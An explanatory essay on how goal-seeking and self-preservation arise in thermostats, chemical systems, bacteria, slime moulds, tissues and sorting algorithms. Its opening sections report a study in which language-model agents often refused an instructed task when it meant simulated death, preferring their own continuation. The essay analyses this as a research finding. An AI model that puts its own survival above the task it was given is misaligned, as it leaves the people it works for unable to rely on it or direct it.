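# How autonomy, goal-setting and self-preservation arise in natural and artificial systems

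## What cognitive-like behaviour is and what makes it spontaneous

Cognitive-like behaviour is behaviour that looks like the work of a mind, such as pursuing a target or avoiding danger, in a system that may not have one. Biologists find it in single cells, engineers build it into machines, and AI researchers now report it in programs that run on language models. The most studied cases are those in which nobody built the behaviour in. Systematic work on them began with cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control in animals and machines, and now also draws on chemistry, evolutionary biology and AI research.

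A robot vacuum cleaner stops cleaning and drives back to its charger when its battery runs low. A bacterium swims towards the sugar in a drop of water. A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that chooses actions step by step in an environment and sees their results. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) told such agents to fetch treasure on a simulated grid. When the only route led through lethal poison, several models that had obeyed every time on a safe route obeyed in only a third of runs.

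All three behaviours keep something going, and a viewer who saw only the movements could describe them in the same words. But behaviours that achieve similar things can come from different processes. The vacuum cleaner's program compares the battery's charge with a threshold. In the bacterium, a chain of chemical reactions links sensors on the cell's surface to the motors that drive it. The language model computes likely continuations of the text it is given.

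Whether anyone specified the behaviour is a separate question. Unlike the bacterium's swimming, the docking routine was written by an engineer. The agent's case is less clear, because its instructions did not include survival as a goal but did include a warning that an agent stepping on poison "will die soon". The agent might also turn back because dying would stop it from collecting treasure, in which case turning back would be a way of following its instruction to collect it.

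### Goals and negative feedback

A goal is a state that a system tends to reach from different starting points and despite disturbances. The system need not be aware of it. Being at the charger is a goal of the vacuum cleaner, because it gets there from the bedroom or the hall and steers round a chair that someone has moved. The simplest mechanism that can produce this behaviour is negative feedback, in which a deviation from some state triggers changes that reduce the deviation.

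In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) describes a thermostat that controls a gas-heated bath. When the temperature rises, a capsule swells and moves a lever, which turns down the gas tap. The flame shrinks and the temperature falls. If the bath gets too cold, the opposite happens at each step.

If the thermostat is set to 37°C, the bath is at 40°C, and each trip round the loop removes half of the remaining error, the error runs 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on towards zero. In general, if *x* is the error and *k* the strength of the correction, the next error is (1 − *k*)*x*, which shrinks as long as *k* lies between 0 and 2. If one part is fitted backwards, so that warmth opens the tap, *k* becomes negative. At *k* = −0.5, the error runs 3, 4.5, 6.75. Ashby calls this a runaway and notes that nothing in the loop then limits the temperature, so predicting it would require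 other facts, such as the melting point of the solder. Too strong a correction also makes the error grow. At *k* = 2.5, the bath swings from 3 degrees too warm to 4.5 too cold, then to 6.75 too warm.

The working thermostat and the runaway one have the same lever, tap and capsule, so the goal cannot be in any of these parts. It depends on how the whole loop is connected. Having a goal does not require anything like intelligence. A pendulum pushed to the right develops a force to the left, and Ashby calls this goal-seeking, although philosophers dispute whether such descriptions explain anything. His definition is so wide that having a goal is a very modest achievement.

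### Staying within limits

Living things have some goals that they cannot miss by much, and Ashby calls the quantities involved "essential variables". One is the concentration of glucose in human blood, which should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it drops below about 0.07, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. When it climbs too high, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver removes glucose from the blood. Ashby defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. By this definition, an antelope's search for a river is the same kind of behaviour as sweating, because both keep a variable within its limits, although the antelope's feedback loop includes more of its surroundings.

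Viability is how far a system is from the conditions under which it would cease to exist. For an agent on the grid, this depends only on its stored energy. Moving uses 2 units, standing still uses 1, and the program deletes an agent when its energy runs out. An agent with 20 units that keeps moving and finds no food will be deleted after ten moves.

Self-preservation is behaviour that makes a system's own continuation more likely, whatever causes the behaviour. The agent's retreat from the poison counts, but it preserves only the character on the grid. When the program deletes that character, the language model that chose its moves remains unchanged on a company's computers. Similarly, a flat battery stops the vacuum cleaner without destroying it, so docking preserves the machine's operation.

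### Order that nobody directs

An engineer arranged the thermostat's parts to correct errors. People tend to assume that someone must have arranged anything highly ordered. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Self-Organization* (1997), considers this assumption central to the argument from design. Ashby's larger idea was that parts can become organised without anyone arranging them. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), he examined whether a machine whose present state determines its next one could still undergo "spontaneous changes of internal organisation".

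The later form of the argument, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, is that most of the states a system could be in are unstable. The system leaves those states and stays in the few stable ones, and in that sense it selects. The states that remain have resisted disturbance, which in a system with many parts usually means that the parts fit one another. Negative feedback explains how an error-correcting arrangement works. The settling argument adds a reason to expect such arrangements even where nobody built them, since unstable arrangements do not last.

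Ashby turned the idea into a machine, the homeostat. Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to Ashby (1962), *Principles of the self-organizing system*, describes it as having a few essential variables and a higher level that switches on when they leave their safe range and resets the machine's internal connections at random. If the new wiring brings the variables back into range, the machine keeps it. Otherwise, the machine fails. The resetting mechanism is designed, but no one chooses the final wiring.

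The argument is overstated in places. Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, points out that some chaotic systems never settle and instead pass through nearly all of their possible states. Many that do settle reach an uninteresting state, as a cup of tea does when it cools to room temperature. Ashby also came to deny that anything can change its own organisation, where "organisation" means the rule that takes each state to the next. If the rule seems to vary with the state, the true rule is a longer one that already includes that variation, and it has not changed. If the rule varies with an outside input, the change came from outside the system.

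Most later writers use "self-organisation" in a looser and more useful sense, to mean order that arises from local interactions among parts, with no part or outsider directing the whole. The bacterium's membrane is an example. Fatty molecules in water line up into a sheet because of how each one interacts with the water and with its neighbours, and no molecule contains a plan of the sheet. The vacuum cleaner is not self-organised, because it was put together on an assembly line.

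Even the looser sense depends on the observer. Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, repeats the cybernetician Stafford Beer's example of thawing ice cream, which becomes more disordered in the physical sense but more pleasant to eat. Gershenson and Francis Heylighen argued in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* (2003) that any changing system can count as self-organising if one observes it "properly". If so, calling a system self-organising is weak evidence that it has goals, and even weaker evidence that it acts to preserve itself.

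### Systems that make their own parts

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a much stricter condition, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that carry out those processes, as well as the boundary that holds them together. A car factory doesn't qualify because it makes cars, not factories. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes a minimal chemical version. Molecule A breaks down into B and some waste; B turns into C and a membrane molecule; C combines with food to give two molecules of A, one more than the loop started with. The membrane keeps the chemicals close enough to go on reacting, and the reactions replace the membrane as it decays. Biologists have not widely adopted autopoiesis as a test for life, but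 it shows clearly what "keeping itself going" can literally mean.

Autonomy is the property of a system whose own activity produces and maintains the conditions it depends on. Such a system is precarious, meaning that it ceases to exist unless its activity keeps renewing it. A bacterium is autonomous in this sense, and it falls apart if its chemistry stops. A vacuum cleaner sold as autonomous can stay switched off for a year and remain intact. It is autonomous only in the looser, more common sense that it works without supervision.

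Agency is the capacity to act on the surroundings in pursuit of a goal. By that definition, the vacuum cleaner has some agency. Barandiaran also requires an agent to be a distinct individual, to be the source of its own actions, and to act by a norm of its own. The bacterium meets these conditions because its own chemistry, which would run down without food, makes sugar good for it. Robots do not meet them, since they rely on people for their design and continued existence.

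Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same conditions to language models and find that the models fall short. A model's activity does not produce the model or even directly affect it, and the model does not generate its own goals. It is also only partly the source of its exchanges with the world.

Ashby and Barandiaran disagree about where a goal has to come from. Ashby describes an automatic anti-aircraft gun that corrects each shot using radar echoes from the target and from its own shell-bursts, and argues that its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a gun with a human crew. Barandiaran thinks this likeness doesn't settle the question, because the gun has no stake in hitting the aeroplane. Both can be right about the gun. Ashby's account is enough to predict where the next shell will burst, but to work out whether the gun would protect itself if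 nobody had arranged for it to do so, we need to know what the gun depends on and whether its own activity maintains it.

### Four sources of a behaviour

A behaviour can come from physical dynamics, natural selection, a designer's code or training. Most behaviours have more than one of these sources. For example, natural selection shaped how bacteria swim, but the underlying chemistry already existed. A behaviour is spontaneous if no designer coded it and no reward or training target specifies it. Which behaviours this definition excludes depends on their source.

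In physical dynamics, a spontaneous pattern is one that forms without a template. When a thin layer of liquid is heated strongly enough from below, the even flow of heat breaks up into a pattern of circulating currents known as Bénard cells. The heat does not specify the pattern, which comes from the liquid's own motion.

In natural selection, "spontaneous" means without foresight, not by accident. Ashby distinguishes two events that are both called adaptation. A species evolves the ability to shiver through selection over many generations, and cold then triggers shivering in an individual animal. The bacterium swims towards sugar because ancestors that did so left more descendants. This history explains why the behaviour is useful even though nobody planned it. A moth's lamp-circling is spontaneous in a stronger sense, because circling lamps did not benefit its ancestors.

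Explicit programming leaves the least room for spontaneous behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner's docking is not spontaneous, because its engineers programmed it to dock. If the same machine keeps shuttling between two chair legs because two sensible rules interact badly, that behaviour is spontaneous in the sense that the engineers wrote the rules but did not foresee the result.

Training is the awkward case. A language model starts as a network whose parameters are random numbers. In pretraining, the network takes in the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example "Elephants don't play", where the text continues with "chess" and an untrained network might favour "purple". GPT-3, a model from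 2020, was trained this way on about 300 billion words and word fragments.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses and use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. The rewards may be based on ratings by humans or by another model. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but nobody writes a rule telling the model to turn back at poison.

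So the agent's retreat is spontaneous if no training target or reward specified self-preservation, though it may still have a traceable origin. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that a model trained to predict such writing learns to reason the same way. In Ashby's terms, training would have built the mechanism and the warning about poison would have triggered it.

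The explanation is plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm it. They tested finished commercial models, so the caution could equally have come from post-training. Three of the eight models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) complied in every run despite the poison, although they too had learned from enormous amounts of human text.

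## Chemical systems and single cells that act to keep themselves going

Physical dynamics can produce behaviour without a designer, training or ancestors, so studying them can help show how little self-preservation requires. In *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms*, Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues (2023) describe several non-living systems that move or rearrange themselves in ways that prolong their own activity. They suggest that similar systems existed before genes did, but do not claim that any of their examples played a part in the origin of life.

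### Spots that climb towards their supply

One of these systems exists only in computer simulations. In the Gray–Scott model, two chemicals spread over a flat surface, and one of them, V, makes more of itself out of the other, U:

2V + U → 3V

If *u* and *v* are the concentrations of the two chemicals at some point, the standard equations for how they change are:

∂*u*/∂*t* = *D*ᵤ∇²*u* − *uv*² + *F*(1 − *u*)

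∂*v*/∂*t* = *D*ᵥ∇²*v* + *uv*² − (*F* + *k*)*v*

The first term in each equation describes diffusion, which spreads a chemical from where it is concentrated to where it is scarce. The reaction turns U into V at the rate *uv*², where *v* is squared because the reaction needs two molecules of V and one of U. *F* sets how fast fresh U flows in and old material washes out, and *k* sets how fast V breaks down, in addition to washing out.

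With suitable settings, V gathers into round spots that last indefinitely. Each spot is precarious because V constantly drains away and only the reaction replaces it. If V disappears completely, the reaction cannot restart, because it needs existing V to produce more. A spot has no membrane, so it is not autopoietic in the strict sense.

Suppose U is more plentiful north of a spot. If we ignore diffusion, V builds up where *uv* is greater than *F* + *k* and drains away where it is smaller. Let *F* + *k* be 0.1 and *v* be 0.3 at both edges of the spot. At the northern edge, where *u* is 0.4, *uv* is 0.12 and V builds up. At the southern edge, where *u* is 0.3, *uv* is 0.09 and V drains away. The spot therefore grows in the north and dies off in the south, so its centre moves north. It cannot simply get bigger, because U has to diffuse in from outside and the middle would run short of it.

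Egbert and colleagues saw spots climb in this way in every range of settings they tried. The climbing is spontaneous, since the equations contain no sensor and no instruction to move. The spot heads for U because U sustains it. If U slowed the production of V, the northern edge would shrink and the spot would not climb. In other simulations, spots move away from a toxin that inhibits the reaction.

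A slightly richer simulation produces behaviour that looks like planning. A disc has to keep making a substance Z from two ingredients, X and Y, and all three decay. One resource lets it make X, another lets it make Y, and the two are some distance apart. The disc always moves towards whichever side of it is making Z faster. This rule sends it back and forth between the resources, because staying at one leaves it short of the ingredient that the other lets it make. The disc has no map or schedule, and its only record of where it has been is the amount of X and Y inside it.

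### Droplets that swim

Oil droplets do something similar in a real dish. The droplets that matter here carry their own chemical fuel, and they move in four steps:

1. A reaction between the oil and the surrounding water changes the surface tension, the force that pulls a liquid's surface together. By chance, or because the water is uneven, the change is larger on one side.
2. Liquid at the surface flows from where the tension is low to where it is high, which is known as Marangoni flow. This sets the inside of the droplet circulating, and friction with the water drives the droplet along.
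3. The reaction goes faster in alkaline water. If one side of the dish is more alkaline, the difference in tension is greatest on that side of the droplet.
4. The circulation turns to line up with this difference, and the droplet heads for the alkaline water, where the reaction that moves it works better.

Egbert and colleagues argue that the droplet moves towards alkaline water only because such water speeds up the reaction. They expect that the droplet would move towards acid if acid sped up the reaction instead and nothing else changed. They also point out that only the surface chemistry is precarious. The oil droplet remains when the reaction stops, much as a robot vacuum cleaner stays intact when its battery runs out.

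Some moving droplets don't fit this description, because an outside gradient can push a droplet along. In *Towards Animate Droplets*, Forth, Malinowski and Volpe (2025) discuss droplets that navigate mazes. They allow that such droplets have rudimentary autonomy, by which they mean handling several inputs and choosing among responses without outside control. But they add that one could easily say the droplets just follow a concentration gradient between walls. They consider autonomy the least developed part of droplet research, even in this looser sense.

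Recent measurements show more clearly how droplets behave when they have no target to move towards. In *Artificial life of an active droplets system*, Scandola, Holler and colleagues (2025) floated 25 red and 25 blue droplets on a detergent solution in a dish about 8.6 cm wide and filmed them for three to six hours. The droplets contained ethyl salicylate, an oily liquid that alters the water's surface tension as it leaks out. The red and blue droplets differed only in their dye.

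To measure coordination, the researchers averaged the droplets' directions of motion, which gives 1 if all of them move the same way and about 0.2 (one over the square root of 25) if 25 droplets move at random. Both colours began near the random value. Later the blue droplets packed into a hexagonal cluster and their score rose to about 0.5. By then they had lost most of their own propulsion, and the red droplets, which were still active, were pushing the whole cluster around, so the higher score was not a sign of flocking. Eventually all the droplets stopped, with the blue cluster trapped inside a ring of red ones. The same sequence appeared in all three runs that the team analysed.

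The droplets stop because the ethyl salicylate they release gradually saturates the water and the air above it, which evens out the differences in surface tension. So their activity uses up the conditions it depends on, whereas an autonomous system's activity maintains them.

Complicated movement is also weak evidence of a complicated cause. Adachi, Kojima and Ikegami (2024), in *Spatiotemporal characterization of emergent behavior of self-propelled oil droplet*, filmed single droplets of the same kind for half an hour at a time while varying their size and composition. The moving droplets traced circles, spirals, back-and-forth lines or chaotic paths. The team classified 920 three-minute segments, 627 of them as spirals. A simulation with a few driving forces and random noise reproduced the overall behaviour.

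### Responding to viability

The spots and the alkaline-seeking droplets both show what Egbert and colleagues call viability-based behaviour, which responds to how well a system's own self-maintaining processes are going. Most familiar behaviour responds instead to a feature of the surroundings, such as a smell or a light.

This is simple because the system does not need a separate sensor for each thing that matters. Temperature, acidity, food and poison all affect the speed of the reaction, so that speed reflects their combined effect. If a simulated organism's metabolism changes so that it needs different conditions, viability-based movement takes it to the new conditions without any change in the rule. A system with a fixed response to one chemical would keep heading for the old conditions.

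This response is limited because it depends only on current conditions at the system's location. A spot will move towards higher concentrations of U even if something is about to destroy everything there. Nothing in the mechanism represents the future, so a spot cannot move to a worse position now to reach a better one later. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that moving towards what is good at the moment can hasten a system's destruction.

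A chemical parasite can sometimes help its host by accident. In one set of simulations, a third chemical, W, feeds on V in the same way that V feeds on U. The V-spot moves away from W while W moves towards V, creating an endless chase. In several conditions, the chase carries the pair into areas where U has not yet run out, and they grow and spread faster than V does alone.

Some self-preservation arises in even simpler systems. White ice reflects sunlight and cools its surroundings, which helps the ice to last. Egbert and colleagues prove that, in a wide class of systems like this one, an effect on the local temperature can widen the range of sunlight in which some ice survives but can never narrow it. Even black ice, which warms its surroundings, therefore survives in at least as wide a range as ice of the same grey as the rock.

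Their toy model of an icecap shows why. The local temperature settles at 100 × (1.5 − *Q*) × *E*, where *Q* is the average reflectivity of the land and *E* is the strength of the sun, and ice melts above 40. Grey ice, with a reflectivity of 0.5 like the rock, survives until *E* reaches 0.4. White ice, with a reflectivity of 1, survives until 0.8. Black ice, with a reflectivity of 0, warms the land, but less so as it shrinks. At *E* = 0.35 it stops shrinking when it covers about 29 per cent of the land, and it disappears only at 0.4, as grey ice does.

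The icecap's effect on its surroundings can help it to persist, even though it has no metabolism, does not move and did not evolve. Self-preservation in this broad sense is common and arises easily, and we can infer very little from it about what else a system can do.

### What a bacterium adds

Evolved cells can respond to things that have not yet affected their metabolism. *Escherichia coli*, a human gut bacterium, swims by rotating several long filaments. When the filaments turn one way, they form a bundle and drive the cell forward in a fairly straight "run" of about a second. When some turn the other way, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a roughly random direction.

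At the size of a single cell, drag from the water is so strong that a cell that stops swimming comes to rest within about the width of an atom (Larson 2023, *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*). *E. coli* is also too short to reliably compare the concentration of an attractive chemical, such as sugar, at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with that of the recent past. If the concentration has been rising, the cell tumbles less often, so runs in a good direction last longer. Over many runs the cell drifts towards the source without ever steering. Larson notes that the green alga *Chlamydomonas*, which is much larger and only distantly related, also alternates between straight swimming and abrupt turns.

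For the comparison to work, the cell needs a memory a few seconds long. Receptors on its surface control an internal signal that makes tumbling more likely. When an attractant binds to them, the signal drops at once. Enzymes then slowly attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which raises the signal again. If *a* is the receptors' activity, *a*₀ its resting level and *m* the amount of tagging, a simple version of the process is:

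d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*)

Engineers call this integral feedback because *m* adds up (integrates) the past differences between the resting level of activity and the actual level. Tagging keeps changing as long as there is any difference, so the activity can settle only at *a*₀, whatever the concentration of attractant.

Suppose the resting level is 10 and the activity equals *m* minus the effect of the attractant. With no attractant, *m* is 10. If the cell swims into attractant with an effect of 4, the activity drops to 6 and the cell tumbles less. If the tagging makes up half of the remaining shortfall each second, *m* rises to 12, 13 and 13.5, and the activity recovers to 8, 9 and 9.5. When the activity is back at 10, *m* is 14. The cell now tumbles at its normal rate, and another rise of 4 will have the same effect as the first. If the attractant suddenly disappears, the activity jumps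 to 14 and the cell tumbles more. The tags therefore record the recent background, and the cell responds to changes from it.

In experiments published in 1969, the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly metabolise and ignores others that it uses readily. Its receptors detect particular molecules that were worth approaching in its ancestors' surroundings, whether or not those molecules benefit the cell now. Biologists call this metabolism-independent chemotaxis, where chemotaxis means movement along a chemical gradient.

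Other bacteria behave more like the chemical spots. Their swimming depends on how well their metabolism is running, so they gather wherever it runs best. Egbert and colleagues report that the strategy varies with the species and the attractant, and that some species use both strategies.

A receptor can detect a trace of food before it makes any difference to the cell's energy supply, but it also responds to useless molecules of the right shape. Behaviour driven by metabolism is less prone to this error and can respond to a new food as soon as the cell can digest it, but it cannot respond to anything that has no metabolic effect yet. A cell's approach to a chemical therefore does not by itself show that the cell is tracking its own viability. To test this, an experimenter has to separate the chemical from its benefit, as Adler did.

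### How a slime mould finds short paths

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends part of its life as a single giant cell with millions of nuclei. It can spread over 900 square centimetres and crawl at up to 5 cm an hour (Reid 2023, *Thoughts from the forest floor*). The cell forms a network of tubes behind its advancing edge, and its contents flow back and forth through them every few minutes. The tube walls soften and contract more often near food, which draws material in, and they stiffen in response to repellents such as light.

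In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a slime mould fill a maze and put food at two points. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes, until a single tube followed the shortest path between the food sources. The researchers wrote that this showed "a primitive intelligence".

The usual explanation is that tubes with more flow widen while the others shrink. For a narrow tube of radius *R* and length *L*, the flow *Q* is proportional to *R*⁴ and to the difference in pressure between its ends, and inversely proportional to *L*. A tube twice as wide therefore carries sixteen times as much. If *D* is the part of this that depends on the tube's width, so that *Q* = *D* × (pressure difference)/*L*, the standard model of how a tube changes is:

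d*D*/d*t* = *f*(|*Q*|) − *rD*

Here *f* is a function that increases with flow, and *r* is the rate at which an unused tube withers.

Suppose two tubes join the same two food sources, and one is twice as long as the other. At first they are equally wide, so the short tube carries twice as much flow. If each tube's *D* then becomes equal to the flow it has just carried, the ratio between the two flows doubles each round, from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1, and the short tube's share of the total rises from 67 to 80 to about 89 per cent. Flow concentrates in the short tube without any part of the cell measuring either route, because a tube's length affects its flow and its flow affects its width, which makes small differences grow.

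A real slime mould sometimes keeps more than one path in its network. When Nakagaki's group laid out food in the pattern of the railway stations around Tokyo, the cell connected the food in about 26 hours, and the resulting networks were about as efficient as the real rail network. Reid explains that a single break would disconnect the shortest possible network, and that natural selection has favoured a compromise between short routes and spare links.

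The maze result is solid evidence that the cell can find a short path, but not that it learns. Reid points out that nobody has made the same slime mould solve the same maze twice. Some other mazes are also easier than they look, because their walls cut right through the gel on the floor. The smell of the food can then spread only along the corridors, so a slime mould that follows it will automatically take the shortest route.

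### Learning to ignore something

Habituation, a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus, is evidence of learning. A response can also decline because the organism is tired or its sensors have stopped working, so researchers have drawn up ten hallmarks to tell these cases apart. In habituation, for example, the response should recover after a rest, and the decline should be specific to the repeated stimulus.

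In 2016, Romain Boisseau and colleagues ran the main experiment on *Physarum*. Each day for nine days, a slime mould had to cross a bridge of gel to reach fresh food. Some bridges contained quinine, a bitter substance that slows slime moulds down. Three groups, of 68, 82 and 100 slime moulds, crossed different sequences of bridges, and the experimenters timed the crossings. This account of the setup comes from *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026).

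Boisseau's team had slime moulds cross bridges with quinine, a repellent, day after day, and they crossed faster and faster. After two days of bridges without quinine, they were slow on quinine again. Their speed on plain bridges did not depend on how often they had crossed quinine, so the training had not simply made them faster or more tired. Slime moulds that had got used to quinine still responded to caffeine, another repellent, and vice versa.

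It is less clear what stores the memory. Earlier work had shown that slime moulds take in the repellent and retain it, which appears to be closely involved in habituation. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* (2023) describes a repeat of the training that produced habituation after four days. The network that the cell formed at its destination also changed from a branching tree to a mesh as training went on, and the researchers suspected that part of the memory lies in the network's shape.

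*Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds, contracts into a ball when something touches it. When a harmless touch keeps recurring, the cell contracts less, which Nishi and colleagues cite as an example of habituation in a single-celled organism. Critics questioned early reports of the cell's flexible behaviour because other researchers had trouble reproducing them, but more recent experiments have confirmed and extended the main results.

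Earlier work had suggested that each cell gradually becomes less likely to contract. In 2023 Deepa Rajan and colleagues used an automatic device to tap individual cells with a fixed force, and found that each cell switches in a single step from a high probability of contracting to a low one. Because different cells switch at different times, the average across many cells can look like a gradual decline. If 100 cells all contract at first and each tap makes a tenth of the remaining responders stop for good, the numbers contracting will be 100, 90, 81, 73 and so on. The cells still contracted when tapped harder, which is hard to explain by exhaustion.

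Habituation can occur even in cells that are not free-living organisms. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* (Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on human kidney cells engineered to respond electrically to light. Their response shrank over repeated flashes and recovered when the flashes stopped. A kidney cell in a dish gains nothing by ignoring light, so habituation alone does not show that a system is acting to preserve itself. But it can contribute to self-preservation, for instance when a slime mould habituates to a harmless barrier and crosses it to reach food.

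### How little machinery it takes

Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026), in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, designed gene circuits that would make *E. coli* habituate. They simulated the circuits but did not build them in cells. A signal molecule enters the cell and binds to a receptor, which switches on two genes. One makes a fluorescent protein, *G*, which is the response. The other makes a repressor, *I*, which blocks the production of *G*. If *s* is the strength of the signal at the receptor, the two amounts change as follows:

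d*I*/d*t* = *α* × *s*²/(1 + *s*²) − *γI*

d*G*/d*t* = *β* × *s*²/(1 + *s*²) × 1/(1 + *I*²) − *λG*

The repressor breaks down much more slowly than the fluorescent protein. In the example that Pla-Mauri and Solé simulate, *γ* is 0.01, *λ* is 1, and a pulse lasting one unit of time arrives every ten units. During the nine units between pulses, about 91 per cent of the repressor survives but almost none of the fluorescent protein does. The repressor therefore accumulates from pulse to pulse, and each pulse produces a smaller response. The cell makes *G* at half the original rate when *I* reaches 1, and at a tenth of that rate when *I* reaches 3.

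If the pulses are too far apart, the memory fades between them. When a pulse adds as much repressor as the cell already contains, the total grows only if the gap between pulses is shorter than (ln 2)/*γ*, or about 69 units. Faster production of the repressor strengthens the learning by making the decline steeper, but it also weakens the first response.

Small changes to the circuit give other kinds of learning. If the repressor blocks a second repressor that normally holds back the receptor, each pulse leaves the cell with more receptors, so the response grows. This is called sensitisation. Adding back one connection from the first circuit makes the response grow at first and then decline. A third design responds more strongly to several short pulses than to one long pulse of the same total length, much as people often remember more when they space out their studying.

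Real bacteria may not learn in this way. Pla-Mauri and Solé point out that the parts of these circuits are common in bacteria, but a memory also needs a protein that lasts through several stimuli. Growing cells dilute their proteins every time they divide, and making large amounts of a protein uses a lot of the cell's resources. *E. coli* can divide about every two hours, which is barely longer than such circuits take to act. *Stentor*, which is about 100,000 times larger and takes two or three days to reproduce, has far more time to benefit from what it learns.

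The mathematical model that Nishi and colleagues fitted to the 2016 quinine data does not include genes. It is also a simulation, although the data came from real slime moulds. It divides the cell into a front and a rear, with pressures *p*_f and *p*_r. The tip advances at a speed proportional to *p*_r − *p*_f. Quinine changes the chemistry at the front so that *p*_f rises, which slows the tip. Some of the chemical responsible then diffuses to the rear and raises *p*_r as well.

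When the quinine is gone, the difference between the two pressures quickly returns to normal. The fitted values imply that any excess in this difference halves about every 1.3 hours. But both pressures remain higher than before, and this shared excess takes about 31 hours to halve. It has no effect on a plain bridge, where only the difference matters. It does have an effect on the next quinine bridge, because quinine also makes the front chemical break down about 13 times faster, and more is lost when there is more of it to start with. Quinine therefore raises the front pressure by less than it did the first time, and the tip slows less. After two days without quinine, about two thirds of the shared excess has gone, and the slime mould is slow on quinine again.

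The memory in this model is just the amount of one chemical left in the cell. Two linear equations for the pressures and one for the speed, with seven fitted parameters, reproduce the three main findings with a typical error of about 0.9 hours. But changing some parameters by 5 per cent alters the crossing times a great deal, and in some cases the simulated tip moves backwards until the quinine is gone.

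The model also lacks some of the hallmarks of habituation. It does not habituate faster when the stimulus is more frequent, and it has no long-term habituation. It also cannot reproduce the result of the caffeine control as it stands. It represents a repellent only as present or absent, so a simulated slime mould habituated to quinine would also be habituated to caffeine. The simulated cell would need at least one more variable, such as a separate store of each substance, to distinguish the two.

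## How groups of simple parts come to behave as one goal-seeking whole

A slime mould's tubes all belong to a single cell, but an animal has many cells, each responding mostly to its neighbours and the fluid around it. Together these cells build a body of a definite shape, and in some species they restore that shape after damage.

### Faces that correct themselves

When certain animals lose a limb, their cells grow a new one and stop when it is complete. If experimenters make the facial features of an African clawed frog (*Xenopus laevis*) tadpole form in the wrong places, the features move towards their normal positions as the tadpole becomes a frog. If each part always made the same movements, an eye that started too far back would finish too far back. The normal face is a goal because the tissue reaches it from different starting points and by different routes.

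Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, interprets this as collective problem-solving. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) describes the growth of a body as the behaviour of a "collective intelligence" of cells. The tissue's problem is to move through the space of possible anatomies from its present one to the right one. The paper's definition of intelligence comes from the psychologist William James and requires only some competence at reaching a goal despite obstacles, not a brain or awareness. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) makes the idea more formal by defining biological intelligence as how efficiently a system searches such spaces.

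This view usefully suggests looking for whatever sets the end state. In the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, head cells and tail cells have different voltages. Scientific American reports that if researchers switch the voltages and cut off the tail, a second head grows in its place. Switching the voltages resembles turning the dial on a thermostat, after which the same parts correct towards a different state.

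The view is less useful for predicting which faults the tissue will correct. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) exposed frog embryos to one of two drugs, moved them to a drug-free solution, and measured their faces when they began to feed and again at a later stage of development. In the tadpoles given thioridazine, the shape of the eyes and the angle of the mouth became statistically indistinguishable from normal, and the jaw cartilages improved. In those given ivermectin, the faults persisted or grew, and one jaw cartilage got worse in every animal.

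One cartilage was about equally misplaced in both groups at first, then recovered in one and deteriorated in the other, so the size of the original fault does not explain the difference. The eyes of the ivermectin group started out normal and became misshapen later, which should not happen in tissue that is correcting towards a normal face. Ivermectin may have damaged the correction mechanism or changed the state it corrects towards. Jones and colleagues found raised activity in three genes involved in remodelling only where correction was under way, and the two groups also had different patterns of nerves. These findings fit a damaged mechanism better, but they do not rule out a changed target.

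### Numbers that sort themselves

In living tissue there is always the possibility that some undiscovered mechanism is doing the work. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for similar abilities in a computer program whose every rule they knew. A list of 100 numbers in random order stands for organs in the wrong order along a body. An ordinary sorting program inspects the whole list and moves the numbers about. In this version each number acts separately, according to one of three rules:

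- **Bubble:** a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is the smaller of the two, or with its right neighbour if it is the larger.
- **Insertion:** a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only when everything to its left is already in order.
- **Selection:** each number has a target position, which is at first the far left. It swaps with the number there if it is smaller. If not, its target moves one place to the right.

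All three rules sort the list from any starting order. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as having no feedback, because they include no check on whether a move has helped. But each comparison detects a local error and each swap removes it, so the rules do contain a thermostat's feedback loop on a small scale. The sorted list is a goal of the system, though hardly a spontaneous one, since each rule is a local version of an instruction to sort.

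To imitate damage, the researchers froze up to three of the numbers. Some frozen numbers could not start a swap but could still take part in one, while others could not move at all. At the end of each run, they counted an error wherever the order was broken. The local rules left fewer errors than the conventional programs did. With one, two and three immovable numbers, the selection rule left an average of 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 errors, and the bubble rule left 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37.

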